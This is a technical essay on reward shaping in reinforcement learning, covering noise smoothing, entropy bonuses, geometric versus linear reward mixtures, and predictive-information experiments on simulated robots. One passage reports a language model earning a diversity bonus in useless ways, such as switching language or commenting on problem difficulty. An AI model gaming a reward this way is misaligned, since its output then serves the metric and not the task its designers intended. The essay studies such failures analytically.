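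The return of the noisy policy is a smoothed version of the return of the noiseless one. In the plotted example, the smoothed return has two peaks when the noise is small and one when it is large enough. If the noise then decreases on a well-chosen schedule, gradient ascent can follow the single peak to the best noiseless policy. Optimisation researchers call this continuation. The exact result requires a policy that is linear in its parameters and noise that does not depend on them, and a schedule that works still has to be found by trial and error.

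The one-parameter example shows what averaging does to the peaks. If x is jittered by bell-curve noise with standard deviation s, the average return is

−(x² + s²)/10 + e^(−2s²) cos 2x

The noise leaves the broad hill in place and shrinks the ripples. At s = 0.9, the cosine has a fifth of its original height and the only remaining peak is at 0, which is still the best parameter. But the noisy policy's average reward there is only 0.12, compared with 1 without the noise. This loss disappears when the noise is switched off, unlike the loss from a bonus that moves the peak into another basin.

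Ordinary policy gradient learning may remove the noise too soon, while the local optima are still there. Wang and colleagues show that action values averaged over action noise follow the heat equation, with the noise variance in the role of time. From this they prove that, for a single state with fixed action values, a noisy policy is never a strict local maximum if the learner can adjust both the mean and the variance. Unless the surface is flat, some nearby policy with less noise scores higher, so a learner that adjusts its own noise tends to reduce it. Bolland, Louppe and Ernst therefore argue for choosing the noise to avoid local optima, instead of letting the algorithm set it to maximise the return.

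### When averaging removes the best policy

Averaging lowers narrow peaks more than broad ones. Suppose the return has two bell-shaped peaks, one at x = 0 with height 1 and width 0.1, and one at x = 3 with height 0.8 and width 1. With noise of s = 0.3, the narrow peak shrinks to about a third of its height, while the broad one falls only to 0.77. The broad peak becomes the higher one once s exceeds about 0.08. A learner that follows the smoothed return will then settle on the broad peak and stay there when the noise is faded out.

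Wang and colleagues trained a hopper to stand at four noise levels, with five random seeds each. Training succeeded with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5, so the useful range covered at least a factor of ten in this task. Training failed at 0.005 because the noise was too small to smooth the fractal landscape, and at 5 because it smoothed away the solution.

In their two-dimensional quadrotor model, the vehicle stays level only if its two propellers push equally hard, and any difference flips it over. The best policy is therefore a thin spike in the return landscape. They started training at that policy, which they had computed with a standard method from control theory, but the return collapsed after one round of updates and never recovered. The noise had averaged the spike away, so the gradient led elsewhere. The learner was not trapped in a local optimum, since it had started at the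 global one.

An entropy bonus can have the same effect even when the learner optimises it perfectly. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with two decisions, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first choice leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, a choice between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other choice gives −20. In the bad state, every choice gives −1.

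The best policy for the task goes to the good state and chooses precisely, but an entropy bonus penalizes precision. The entropy of a uniform choice over an interval is the logarithm of its width, so a choice within the safe interval has an entropy of log 0.2 = −1.61, while a free choice in the bad state has log 2 = 0.69. With an entropy weight of 1, the good state is worth 1 − 1.61 = −0.61 and the bad state −1 + 0.69 = −0.31. Discounting by 0.99 gives the values that Zhang and colleagues report, −0.603 and −0.304. The best policy under the combined objective therefore goes to the bad state, where it always loses. If the weight is below about 0.87, the best policy goes to the good state instead.

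They also prove that adding certain intermediate states to any task with continuous actions makes the best policy under the entropy objective do as badly as the worst policy in the original task, without changing the best extrinsic return. Therefore, no single ε holds for an entropy bonus across all tasks.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an algorithm that includes entropy in its estimates of how good each action is. In tests on six simulated control tasks, SAC did worse than PPO without an entropy bonus on the three that need precise actions at critical moments (a fast vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot). It did better on the acrobot, the hopper and a task with a wall between the agent and its goal. In the wall task, PPO moved toward the goal, reduced its noise and got stuck in front of the wall, while SAC found a way around.

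SAC and PPO differ in many ways, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of entropy. In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues trained an additional estimate of action values without the entropy term, and had SAC use it wherever it differed strongly from SAC's usual estimate. The modified algorithm did better than standard SAC on both the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, which is good evidence that the entropy bonus had caused at least part of SAC's failure on them.

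### New local optima

An added reward can also create local optima. If the two returns in the one-parameter example swap roles, the task's return is −x²/10, which has one peak, and adding an intrinsic return of cos 2x produces a total with seven. The sum of two concave functions is concave, so a new peak can appear only if at least one of the two functions curves upward somewhere.

A bonus with only one peak can still create a local optimum. Take the 20-step corridor again, but suppose that a wrong action forfeits the reward without ending the run, so every run has 20 steps and the return is still p²⁰. Now add an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.005 per step, for a total of 0.1 H(p). The highest point is still at almost exactly p = 1, so the objective is coherent with ε close to 0. But entropy peaks at p = ½, where the return rises only faintly with p, so the sum has a second peak there.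 Any learner that starts below about p = 0.76 now moves to that peak and stays.

Bolland and colleagues saw something similar when they trained neural networks in seven small mazes. The agent received a reward of −1 for every action other than standing idle and 1,000 for reaching a target. In five of the mazes, training on the extrinsic return alone often produced an agent that stood still. Adding either a state-entropy or an action-entropy bonus got it moving. But with the action-entropy bonus, the policy tended to settle at a new local optimum where it chose all actions with equal probability. They suspect that this is a local optimum only with respect to the states the agent usually visits. In the other two mazes, training without a bonus already worked well, and both bonuses made the result worse.

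Some bonuses have several peaks by design. *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) multiplies the policy's entropy by a measure of how far the policy is from uniform choice, so that the bonus discourages both fixed and completely random behaviour. In each state, this product has as many maxima as there are actions. Its gradient makes a nearly uniform policy less random, so if the task reward gives no signal there, the bonus can strengthen whichever action is already most likely.

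For language models, the policy that maximises an entropy bonus is especially far from useful behaviour, because the model chooses each token (a word or word fragment) from a very large vocabulary in which few options make sense. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning on language models, reports that a small bonus failed to stop the model's entropy from collapsing, while a large one made the model spread its probability across the vocabulary and produce incoherent text. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proposes measuring entropy only over a reduced set of plausible tokens. This brings the policy that maximises the bonus closer to the one that maximises the task reward, so the same amount of smoothing should introduce less bias. A weighted product of the two rewards can also penalise policies that do well on the bonus and badly on the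 task.

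## Does a geometric mixture keep only the policies that are best for both rewards?

A geometric mixture multiplies the two returns, each raised to a power:

G(θ) = J(θ)^ξ · Jᵢₙₜ(θ)^(1−ξ)

The weight ξ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and neither return can be negative. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016), in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, used a version of this mixture to train a simulated six-legged robot. They write that the combined objective "retains only the concurrent optimizers of both functions", meaning the policies that are optimal for both rewards. If this were always true, a designer could add an intrinsic reward without risking the intended optimum.

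The claim is true when some policy is best for both rewards, but then it is also true of a weighted sum. Without such a policy, the best policy under the product can be optimal for neither reward. A caption in the same paper limits the claim to "an appropriate pair of functions".

### When one policy is best for both

Suppose a policy π* has both the highest extrinsic return, M, and the highest intrinsic return, N, and both are positive. Then for any policy π,

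J(π)^ξ · Jᵢₙₜ(π)^(1−ξ) ≤ J(π)^ξ · N^(1−ξ) ≤ M^ξ · N^(1−ξ)

The last expression is the score of π*, so no policy scores higher. If J(π) is less than M, the second inequality is strict because N is positive. If J(π) equals M but Jᵢₙₜ(π) is less than N, the first is strict because M is positive. A policy therefore ties with π* only if its returns are also M and N, so the maximisers of the product are exactly the joint maximisers. The proof requires M and N to be positive, because if N were 0, every policy would tie at 0.

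A linear mixture with positive weights, ξJ(π) + (1−ξ)Jᵢₙₜ(π), is at most ξM + (1−ξ)N, and again only a policy that maximises both returns reaches that value. This holds even if the returns are negative. Any formula that strictly increases with each return has the same property, so the property is no reason to prefer a product to a sum.

The argument also applies within any small neighbourhood of policies, so if a trap in the extrinsic return is also a local optimum of the intrinsic return, and both returns are positive there, it remains a local optimum of the product at every ξ.

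A joint maximiser exists only if at least one of the best policies for the task also has the highest intrinsic return of any policy. This is a strong condition, because the intrinsic reward takes no account of the task. Montúfar and colleagues themselves expect many policies that maximise predictive information to do badly at a particular task.

### When no policy is best for both

Suppose the agent can choose among three policies, and ξ = 0.75.

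| Policy | Extrinsic return | Intrinsic return | Geometric mixture | Linear mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5.62 | 7.75 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6.73 | 7.00 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 2.51 | 2.75 |

Policy A is best for the task and policy C has the highest intrinsic return, but the geometric mixture picks policy B, which is best for neither reward. The linear mixture picks A.

The ranking under the geometric mixture depends on the ratios of the returns. Moving from A to B multiplies the extrinsic return by 0.8 and the intrinsic return by 4, so B ranks higher when 0.8^ξ · 4^(1−ξ) is above 1, and A ranks higher only when ξ exceeds about 0.861. The ranking under the linear mixture depends on the differences, an extrinsic loss of 2 and an intrinsic gain of 3, so A ranks higher when ξ exceeds 0.6.

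If the agent can randomise, the geometric mixture favours A alone only at an even higher ξ. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability t at the start of each run, and B otherwise. Its expected returns are 8 + 2t and 4 − 3t. At ξ = 0.9, the geometric mixture of these returns is highest at t = 0.8, where they are 9.6 and 1.6. A alone is best only when ξ is at least 0.9375. For the linear mixture the threshold is still 0.6, because a randomised policy's score is a weighted average of the scores of A and B, which is never higher than the larger of the two.

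When the maximum product of the two returns is positive, the policy that achieves it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy improves one return without lowering the other. *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (2019) makes the same point about increasing functions of average rewards. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that if the agent can use any stochastic policy, linear mixtures with suitable weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. In that setting, any policy found by maximizing a positive product can also be found by maximizing a weighted sum.

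In a restricted policy class, a geometric mixture can pick a policy that is best for neither reward. If three policies have task and intrinsic returns of (10, 1), (5, 4) and (1, 10), an equally weighted product picks the second, which no linear mixture does. That helps a designer who wants a compromise between the two rewards, but the intended optimum is still the first policy, which has the highest task return.

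### Units and zero points

One clear advantage of the product is that the policy it ranks highest does not depend on the units of either reward. If the designer multiplies every intrinsic return in the table by 10, all three geometric scores grow by the same factor, 10^0.25, and B still scores highest. The linear scores become 10, 16 and 14, so the top policy under the linear mixture changes from A to B.

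*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) credits Kaneko and Nakamura (1979) with showing that the equally weighted product is the only rule that is Pareto optimal, treats the rewards equally, does not depend on their scale, and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The last property means, roughly, that the choice between two options does not depend on which others are available. These requirements are sensible for a fair compromise, but the rewards should not be treated equally when only one of them defines the task. With equal weights, A and C tie, since 10 × 1 = 2 × 5, although C earns only a fifth of A's extrinsic return.

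In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train language models on a quality score multiplied by a measure of how much each response differs in meaning from others to the same prompt. They explain that they multiply the rewards because of differences in scale. They also tested a sum, after standardising both rewards. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 55.2 per cent with the product, 53.2 with the sum and 48.7 with quality alone. On two other benchmarks, the product and the sum did about equally well. Most of the gain therefore came from rewarding diversity, and the product mainly avoided the need to match scales and tune a weight.

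But adding a constant to the returns can change how the product ranks policies. Adding 3 to every intrinsic return in the table gives A a geometric score of 7.95 and B a score of 7.74, so A now ranks above B. The linear scores all rise by 0.75, so their order stays the same. A designer who switches from a sum to a product therefore has to choose the zero points of the returns instead of their units. Adding the same large constant to both returns makes the geometric mixture rank policies almost exactly as the linear one does.

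Some rewards have no natural zero. Reward models for language are often trained on comparisons between pairs of responses, using a formula that depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding a constant to every score therefore leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it can change which response has the highest product of quality and diversity.

### What happens at zero

The product is zero whenever either return is zero, so a policy that collects a large bonus but achieves nothing at the task scores zero. *ExTra* (2026) uses a similar safeguard in training language models by giving a novelty bonus only for correct answers.

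*ExTra* adds its bonus to the task reward, so a correct but familiar answer still receives the full task reward, whereas in a pure product it may receive very little. Suppose a model gives eight correct answers to a problem, six by the same method and two by methods that no other answer uses. Under the diversity measure of Li and colleagues, each of the six differs from two of the other seven answers and receives 2/7, while each of the two receives 1. Their algorithm subtracts the average reward of the eight answers, which is 0.46, so training makes the six less likely even though they are correct.

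The zero also doesn't stop a model from earning the bonus in useless ways while it solves the task. When Li and colleagues based the diversity reward on unusual word sequences in competition mathematics, the model often switched language or commented on how hard the problem was. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent without a diversity reward and 26.9 per cent with their measure based on meaning.

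In tasks with sparse rewards, an estimated extrinsic return of zero removes the help that an intrinsic reward is supposed to give. If no run in a batch reaches the end of the 20-step corridor, this estimate is zero, so the product is also zero, however many new positions the agent has visited.

A zero in the intrinsic return can also rule out the best policy. Action entropy is zero for any policy that always takes the same action in a given state. If the only optimal policy is deterministic, multiplying by action entropy gives it the lowest possible score. Predictive information is zero when the sensor readings never change, so multiplying by it also gives the lowest score to the optimal policy for a robot whose task is to stand still.

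### Mixing at each step

The proof about joint maximisers concerns the product of two returns. Montúfar and colleagues use a different objective, which multiplies the two rewards at each time step and then averages over time. If rₜ and iₜ are the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards at step t, the objective is the average of rₜ^ξ · iₜ^(1−ξ). This is convenient because it gives the algorithm one ordinary reward per step.

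Hölder's inequality relates the two. If R and I are the averages of rₜ and iₜ, and both are positive, then

average of rₜ^ξ · iₜ^(1−ξ) ≤ R^ξ · I^(1−ξ)

To prove it, start from the fact that a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights. At each step, therefore,

(rₜ/R)^ξ · (iₜ/I)^(1−ξ) ≤ ξ rₜ/R + (1−ξ) iₜ/I

The right-hand side averages to ξ + (1−ξ) = 1. Multiplying both sides by R^ξ · I^(1−ξ) gives the result.

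The gap can be as large as the whole score. Suppose ξ = 0.5 and a policy's rewards alternate between (4, 0) and (0, 4). Its average rewards are (2, 2), and their product with these weights is 2, but its per-step score is 0 because one of the rewards is zero at every step. A policy that earns (1, 1) at every step has a higher per-step score of 1, even though its average is half as large on both rewards. Per-step mixing can therefore rank a jointly best policy below a policy that is worse on both rewards.

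The two sides of the inequality are equal only if rₜ/R = iₜ/I at every step, so the two rewards stay proportional. If the jointly best policy's rewards meet this condition, it remains optimal under the geometric mixture. Its per-step score is then M^ξ · N^(1−ξ), and by Hölder's inequality no other policy can score higher.

Even when the intrinsic reward is constant, a geometric mixture can score two policies differently though they earn the same average task reward. Suppose iₜ is always 1 and ξ = 0.75. A robot that moves at a constant speed of 1 scores 1, while one that alternates between speeds of 0 and 2 has the same average speed but scores 0.84.

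In their main experiments, Montúfar and colleagues also squared the mixture at each step, to dampen low values and amplify high ones. Squaring the product of two whole returns would not change which policy is best, but squaring at each step can. The steady robot still scores 1, but one that alternates between speeds of 0 and 1.7 now scores 1.11, even though its average speed is 0.85. Even at ξ = 1, where the signal contains no predictive information, the algorithm maximises the average squared speed, with the sign of the speed kept, and this can favour a different policy from the average speed.

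The two rewards can also be combined once per run. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places to apply a nonlinear formula: to the rewards at each step, to the totals of each run, or to the expected returns. A linear formula ranks policies the same way in all three places. With a nonlinear formula, taking the expectation and combining the rewards "no longer commute" (*AETDICE*, 2026), so their order can change the result. If half of a policy's runs have totals of (4, 0) and half have (0, 4), its expected returns are (2, 2), whose product is 4, but the product of the totals is 0 in every run.

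Mertens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a month-long schedule for three workers and three tasks that involve toxic substances. Applying their formula to run totals led to a rota that shared the exposure. Applying it to expected returns protected the two more experienced workers at the expense of the third, and applying it to each day mostly kept workers on the tasks that suited their skills. They used three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each version, so the algorithms may account for some of the contrast.

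They also multiplied the three scores together to require all of them to be high. The resulting policy gave the least experienced worker the most toxic task even more often. The product guards only against neglecting one of the scores, and each score was a sum over the three workers, so one worker could do badly without bringing any score to zero.

The choice also affects how hard the problem is to solve. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022) proves that, when the objective is the expected geometric mean of run totals, finding even an approximately optimal policy is computationally intractable, including in problems small enough to write out as a table. Swapping the order of the operations to make a problem easier changes what the agent learns. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method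 that was meant to maximise the expected largest reward in a run but, because of such a swap, effectively maximised the largest expected reward.

### Where the product has its peaks

For the product of expected returns, it is easiest to find the peaks from the logarithm, which has its maxima in the same places wherever G is positive:

∇ log G = ξ ∇J / J + (1−ξ) ∇Jᵢₙₜ / Jᵢₙₜ

At a stationary point, either both gradients are zero or the two terms cancel. At a local optimum of J, the term containing J's gradient is zero, so the learner can leave if the intrinsic return has a slope there. It can leave the intended optimum under the same condition, as it can when the intrinsic reward is added as a bonus.

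Multiplying the equation by J/ξ gives the gradient of a linear mixture, ∇J + λ∇Jᵢₙₜ, with

λ = (1−ξ)J / (ξJᵢₙₜ)

This is an instance of the local linear approximation that Milosevic and Scherf describe, and its weights change with the policy. For an equally weighted product, *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the equivalent formula, which divides each reward by its current return.

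In the three-policy example with ξ = 0.75, λ is 0.13 at C, the worst policy for the task, and 3.3 at A, the best. The bonus therefore has 25 times as much weight at A as at C. A designer who fades out a bonus instead reduces its weight as the agent gets better at the task.

The one-parameter example from the previous section also works for products. Suppose the extrinsic return is e^(−x²/10 + cos 2x), which is always positive and has the same seven peaks as before. Let the intrinsic return be e^(−2(x − 1)²), which has a single peak at 1. With equal weights, the logarithm of the product is half the sum of the two exponents, so both have a single peak, at x = 0.535. The extrinsic return there is now 42 per cent below its maximum.

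### A condition for a single peak

A positive function is log-concave if its logarithm is concave. Zou (2025), in *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof*, collects the main facts for functions of one variable:

- Every positive concave function is log-concave.
- A log-concave function has a single peak, though the peak may have a flat top or lie at the end of the range.
- The product of two log-concave functions is log-concave, but their sum may not be.

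A geometric mixture of two log-concave returns is log-concave at every ξ, because raising a function to a positive power only multiplies its logarithm by that power.

In the 20-step corridor, adding a small entropy bonus to the return created a second peak, but multiplying the return by entropy leaves only one. The return is p²⁰, whose logarithm, 20 log p, is concave. Action entropy is positive and concave for p between 0 and 1, so the logarithm of the weighted product is also concave. Entropy is zero at the best policy, p = 1, so the peak cannot be there. With ξ = 0.75, it is at p = 0.987, where the agent reaches the end in 76 per cent of runs. Raising ξ to 0.95 increases this to 96 per cent.

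If both returns are log-concave, however, the extrinsic return already has a single peak, and there is no inferior peak to remove. To remove one, the intrinsic return has to compensate for the places where log J curves upward. With one parameter, it is enough that

ξ (log J)″ + (1−ξ) (log Jᵢₙₜ)″ < 0

everywhere. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Even when one policy is best for both rewards, their geometric mixture can have more than one peak. Suppose an agent has two positions, starts in either with equal probability, and switches with probability p at each step. Its predictive information, measured over many runs, is 1 bit at p = 0 and at p = 1, because each position then determines the next, and zero at p = ½. Let the extrinsic return be 1 + p, so that p = 1 is best for both rewards. With ξ = 0.75, the mixture falls from 1 at p = 0 to zero at p = ½, then rises to its maximum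 at p = 1. A learner that starts below ½ would reach p = 1 on the task reward alone, but on the mixture it climbs to the local maximum at p = 0 and stays there.

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) prove a stronger guarantee for small problems in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*. If an objective is concave in the visitation frequencies, each of its stationary points is a global optimum. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state, has a separate adjustable probability for each action in each state, and may start in any state. The logarithm of a product of two positive returns is concave in this sense if both come from ordinary rewards, because each return is then linear in the frequencies. But under these conditions the extrinsic return alone also has no suboptimal stationary points, so the guarantee does not apply where smoothing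 is most needed. For objectives that are not concave, *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves only that the learner approaches a stationary point.

All of this assumes taking the logarithm after averaging over runs. Taking it before averaging can change which action is preferred. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the rewards in successive steps multiply. One action has an expected product of 6 and the other 4, but their expected base-2 logarithms are 5/3 and 2, so averaging the logarithms favors the second action.

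### Negative rewards

A fractional power of a negative number is generally not a real number, so a geometric mixture needs a special rule for a robot that moves backwards. Montúfar and colleagues apply the mixture to the size of the extrinsic reward and then restore its sign:

sign(rₜ) · |rₜ|^ξ · iₜ^(1−ξ)

When rₜ is negative, a larger intrinsic reward makes the combined reward more negative. The robot therefore gets a lower reward for moving backwards when its predictive information is high than when it is low. This may be useful if negative rewards are rare and the agent soon learns to avoid them.

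It is a serious problem in tasks where every reward is a penalty. Suppose one policy earns (−1.2, 4) at each step and another earns (−2, 1). The first is better on both rewards, but with ξ = 0.5 it scores −2.19, below the second's −1.41. A policy that maximises both rewards can therefore score worse under the geometric mixture, even when the rewards are constant.

Other ways of avoiding negative numbers also have drawbacks. Replacing negative rewards with zero makes all failures equally bad, which can create a flat region. Adding a constant to make every reward positive affects which policy scores highest. Exponentiating both returns before multiplying them gives e^(ξJ + (1−ξ)Jᵢₙₜ), which ranks policies exactly as the linear mixture does.

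## Did predictive information help simulated robots learn their tasks?

Predictive information helped simulated robots with some tasks that were hard to learn from the task reward alone. In experiments from 2013, robots learned to escape from a walled arena with as little as a fifth of the usual training, but their final performance was equal or worse. A 2016 study of a walking robot found better final performance too. It attributed the gain to a smoother reward landscape but did not measure the landscape. When another group added predictive information to the fitness of evolving agents, perfect solutions became rarer.

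### Measuring predictive information

In full, predictive information is the mutual information between all of a robot's past sensor readings and all of its future ones. That is impractical to calculate for most robots, so Zahedi and colleagues use only two consecutive readings, Sₜ and Sₜ₊₁:

I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ)

The first term is the entropy of a reading, which is high if the sensor takes many values about equally often. The second is the uncertainty that remains about the next reading once the present one is known. With logarithms to base 2, a sensor that registers only 0 or 1 gives these values:

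| Behaviour of the sensor | Entropy | Remaining uncertainty | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Fair coin at each step | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Strict alternation | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Alternation with 10% errors | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |

Predictive information is low when a robot keeps its joints still, because its movement has no entropy, and when it thrashes at random, because its movement is unpredictable. Walking is both varied and regular, so roboticists expected predictive information to help with locomotion.

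Using only two readings makes the measure sensitive to tempo. A sensor that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 is perfectly regular, and its full predictive information is 2 bits because past readings determine which of the four positions in the cycle comes next. But the next reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the current one is, so the one-step version is zero. If the sensor holds each value for ten steps, the one-step version rises to 0.53 bits. Two equally regular gaits can therefore receive very different rewards, depending on how fast the legs move relative to the sampling rate.

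Montúfar and colleagues estimate the probabilities by counting pairs of consecutive readings over the last 100 steps. The intrinsic reward at step t is then

iₜ = Σ p(s′ | sₜ₋₁) log [ p(s′ | sₜ₋₁) / p(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next readings s′. This is large when the previous reading sₜ₋₁ changes the odds for the next one a great deal, and its average over time approximates the predictive information.

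Counting works badly when applied to all of a robot's sensors at once. Their robot has 30 one-bit sensors, which have more than a billion joint states. In 100 steps, a robot moving at random would hardly ever repeat a joint state, so each state in the record would have a single successor and the movement would look perfectly predictable. They therefore calculate the measure for each sensor separately and average the results. A one-bit sensor has only four possible pairs of consecutive readings, so 100 steps are enough. For a fair coin, the estimate averages about 0.007 bits, close to the correct value of 0.

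Zahedi and colleagues used a different shortcut for their robots. They drew 20 random pairs from the 12 joint sensors, calculated the predictive information of each pair, and added up the results. Using more pairs made no difference to the estimate.

Averaging over single sensors discards any information about how the joints move together. Merkh and Montúfar (2019), in *Factorized Mutual Information Maximization*, worked out which behaviours maximise the average. With two one-bit sensors, the average is highest whenever each sensor reads 0 and 1 equally often and each reading determines that sensor's next one, whether the two sensors always agree or are independent of each other. So the average that Montúfar and colleagues used as a reward can be high without coordinated movement, although they write that high predictive information requires it. The joint measure wouldn't reward moving in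 step either, because two sensors that always agree can have at most 1 bit of joint predictive information, while two independent ones can have 2.

Any coordination has to come from the robot's mechanics. Joints that share a body push on each other, so a joint's next position is easier to predict if the others move regularly as well. Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) found some evidence for this in *Higher coordination with less control*. They derived a learning rule from predictive information alone and tested it on chains of robots. Each robot had its own controller and was linked to the others only physically, yet the chains learned to move in a coordinated way.

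### The 2013 experiments

In three simulated tasks, Zahedi and colleagues rewarded robots with a weighted sum of the task reward and predictive information. They expressed the weight as a percentage. At 1 per cent, the largest possible bonus for predictive information was about 1 per cent of the largest possible task reward.

The learning algorithm in these experiments draws a random change to the controller's parameters, runs one episode with the change added and one with it subtracted, and moves the parameters toward the version that scored higher. The controller is deterministic, but the algorithm compares scores at nearby parameters, so it averages over the landscape much as action noise does. The experiments therefore tested what predictive information adds to a search that already smooths the return to some extent.

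The first task was to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and balance it. The reward was zero unless the pole was within 5 degrees of upright. Within that range, it grew as the cart came closer to the centre. Zahedi and colleagues chose this task partly because it conflicts with the bonus. They calculated predictive information from the angle of the pole, which hardly changes when the pole is balanced. They ran each setting 100 times for 10,000 updates.

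With the best of the four controllers, every bonus weight from 1.25 to 5 per cent sped up learning over the first 4,000 updates. After that, the runs without a bonus overtook those at 5 per cent, and by about 5,000 updates they had roughly caught up with those at 2.5 and 3.75 per cent. Only the runs at 1.25 per cent stayed ahead. None of these differences was statistically significant.

In the second task, a six-legged robot had to get as far as possible from its starting point. The designers made this easy by giving the controller a type of rhythm generator known to work for walking, using the same 32 parameters for all six legs, and making the reward rise smoothly with distance. Adding predictive information did not noticeably change the average or the spread of the 100 runs.

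The third task was much harder. Another six-legged robot started inside a walled arena, and its reward was its distance beyond the wall after 25 seconds, or zero if it was still inside. Its controller was a plain neural network with 156 parameters and no built-in rhythm. Zahedi and colleagues ran each setting 30 times and counted the updates until the robot reliably got 5 metres beyond the wall.

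| Height of wall | Updates without bonus | Updates with 1% bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 m | about 5,000 | about 1,000 |

The highest wall was almost half the length of the robot's lower leg. The bonus helped more when escape was harder, but at every wall height, final performance with a bonus was equal to or lower than without one. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that they cannot generally recommend a weighted sum of this kind. They kept the bonus's weight constant throughout and suggest that gradually reducing it might avoid the final loss.

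Their explanation for the faster escapes involves a flat region of the task reward, not a local optimum. Early in training, nearly every change to the controller leaves the robot inside the arena with a reward of zero, so the learner cannot use the task reward to distinguish promising changes from useless ones. The bonus makes the robot try varied movements until one takes it over the wall. This is good evidence that predictive information can get a learner across a flat region, but little evidence on whether it can remove an inferior local optimum.

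The robots also may not have needed predictive information for this. Zahedi and colleagues repeated all three experiments with a simpler bonus, the entropy of the sensor readings, which rewards varied readings whether or not they are predictable. In the cart-pole task, entropy improved the speed of learning and the final result at every weight. In the escape task, the two bonuses did about equally well. A pole on a cart moves so regularly that there is little unpredictability to remove, and Zahedi and colleagues suspect that the second term in the predictive information formula only dampened exploration.

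Zahedi and colleagues chose the learning rate and the initial size of the random changes to suit training without a bonus, then used the same settings for all training. The results may therefore understate the benefit of both bonuses.

### The walking robot of 2016

Two researchers from the 2013 study, working with Montúfar, tried an idea suggested in that study, which was to combine the rewards differently. They trained a simulated six-legged robot called Svenja, modelled on an ant. It has three motorised joints in each leg and 24 independent directions of movement in all. The three legs on each side differ in length, weight and strength. The task reward was forward speed.

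The controller was a neural network with random binary units and, going by the sizes of its layers, 2,774 parameters. Ten times a second it read one bit from each of the 30 sensors and sent one bit to each of the 24 motors. It had no memory and no built-in rhythm. A joint halfway through a swing can give the same one-bit reading whether it is moving forwards or backwards, so the policy cannot distinguish all situations. The return can have local optima for such policies, which makes the smoothing hypothesis at least plausible here.

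Montúfar and colleagues used a policy gradient method with random actions instead of a search over controllers. The reward was the squared per-step geometric mixture of speed and predictive information, with weight ξ on speed. They did 30 training runs for each of five values of ξ. Each run had about 30,000 updates, which is about three and a half days of simulated time.

- At ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.25, where the reward depended mainly on predictive information, the robots did not learn to walk fast.
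- At ξ = 0.5 they did well, but the improvement came late and was still under way when training stopped.
- At ξ = 0.75 they reached the highest speeds of all, whether one compares the best run, the average or the median.
- At ξ = 1, where the reward was speed alone, some runs quickly reached high speeds, but more than half made no significant progress. In some of the others, performance suddenly collapsed.

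This result is stronger than the one from 2013. The difference between a median run that learns to walk and one that doesn't is large, and with 30 runs per setting it is unlikely to be luck. The advantage at ξ = 0.75 also lasted to the end of training. Montúfar and colleagues report similar gains for a lighter, weaker version of the robot with less mobile joints, and for controllers with different numbers of hidden units.

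### Did the landscape become smoother?

Montúfar and colleagues conclude that predictive information smoothed out the local optima of the task reward and preserved its global optima. They base this on learning curves that rise more steadily at ξ = 0.75 than at ξ = 1. They illustrate the idea with a sketch in which multiplying a jagged curve by a smooth one leaves a single peak, but the sketch does not come from the robot's data. Ahmed and colleagues later measured the return along lines between policies for simulated walkers. The same method could have shown whether Svenja's stalled runs were at local optima and whether the bonus removed those optima.

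The stalled runs may have been on a plateau. Every run started with parameters close to zero, so the controller chose its actions almost at random, and runs that made no progress probably stayed near that starting point. Squaring the reward makes this region flatter. At ξ = 1, a robot moving at a tenth of its top speed earns 1 per cent of the top reward instead of 10 per cent.

The gradient estimate is another possible cause. The algorithm reduces an action's credit for later rewards by a quarter at each step, so a reward one second later counts for only about 6 per cent of its value. This makes the estimate less noisy but biased. A run can stop where the biased estimate is zero even though the true gradient of average speed is not. The bonus could help such a run without changing the number of peaks in the speed landscape, for example by rewarding regular leg movements before they produce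 useful speed. The sudden collapses at ξ = 1 look more like the cliffs that Sullivan and colleagues found than local optima.

Montúfar and colleagues also point out that speed and predictive information rise together, with a correlation of 0.79 over all their data. That figure pools all five weights and every stage of training, including many robots that barely moved and so scored low on both. It is not evidence of cause and effect, because the robots in their ξ = 0 runs were trained to maximise predictive information and stayed slow. The correlation also doesn't show that the fastest gait is still the optimum under the product. That is certain only if the fastest gait also has the highest predictive information, and a trend across mostly mediocre gaits is weak evidence about the best one.

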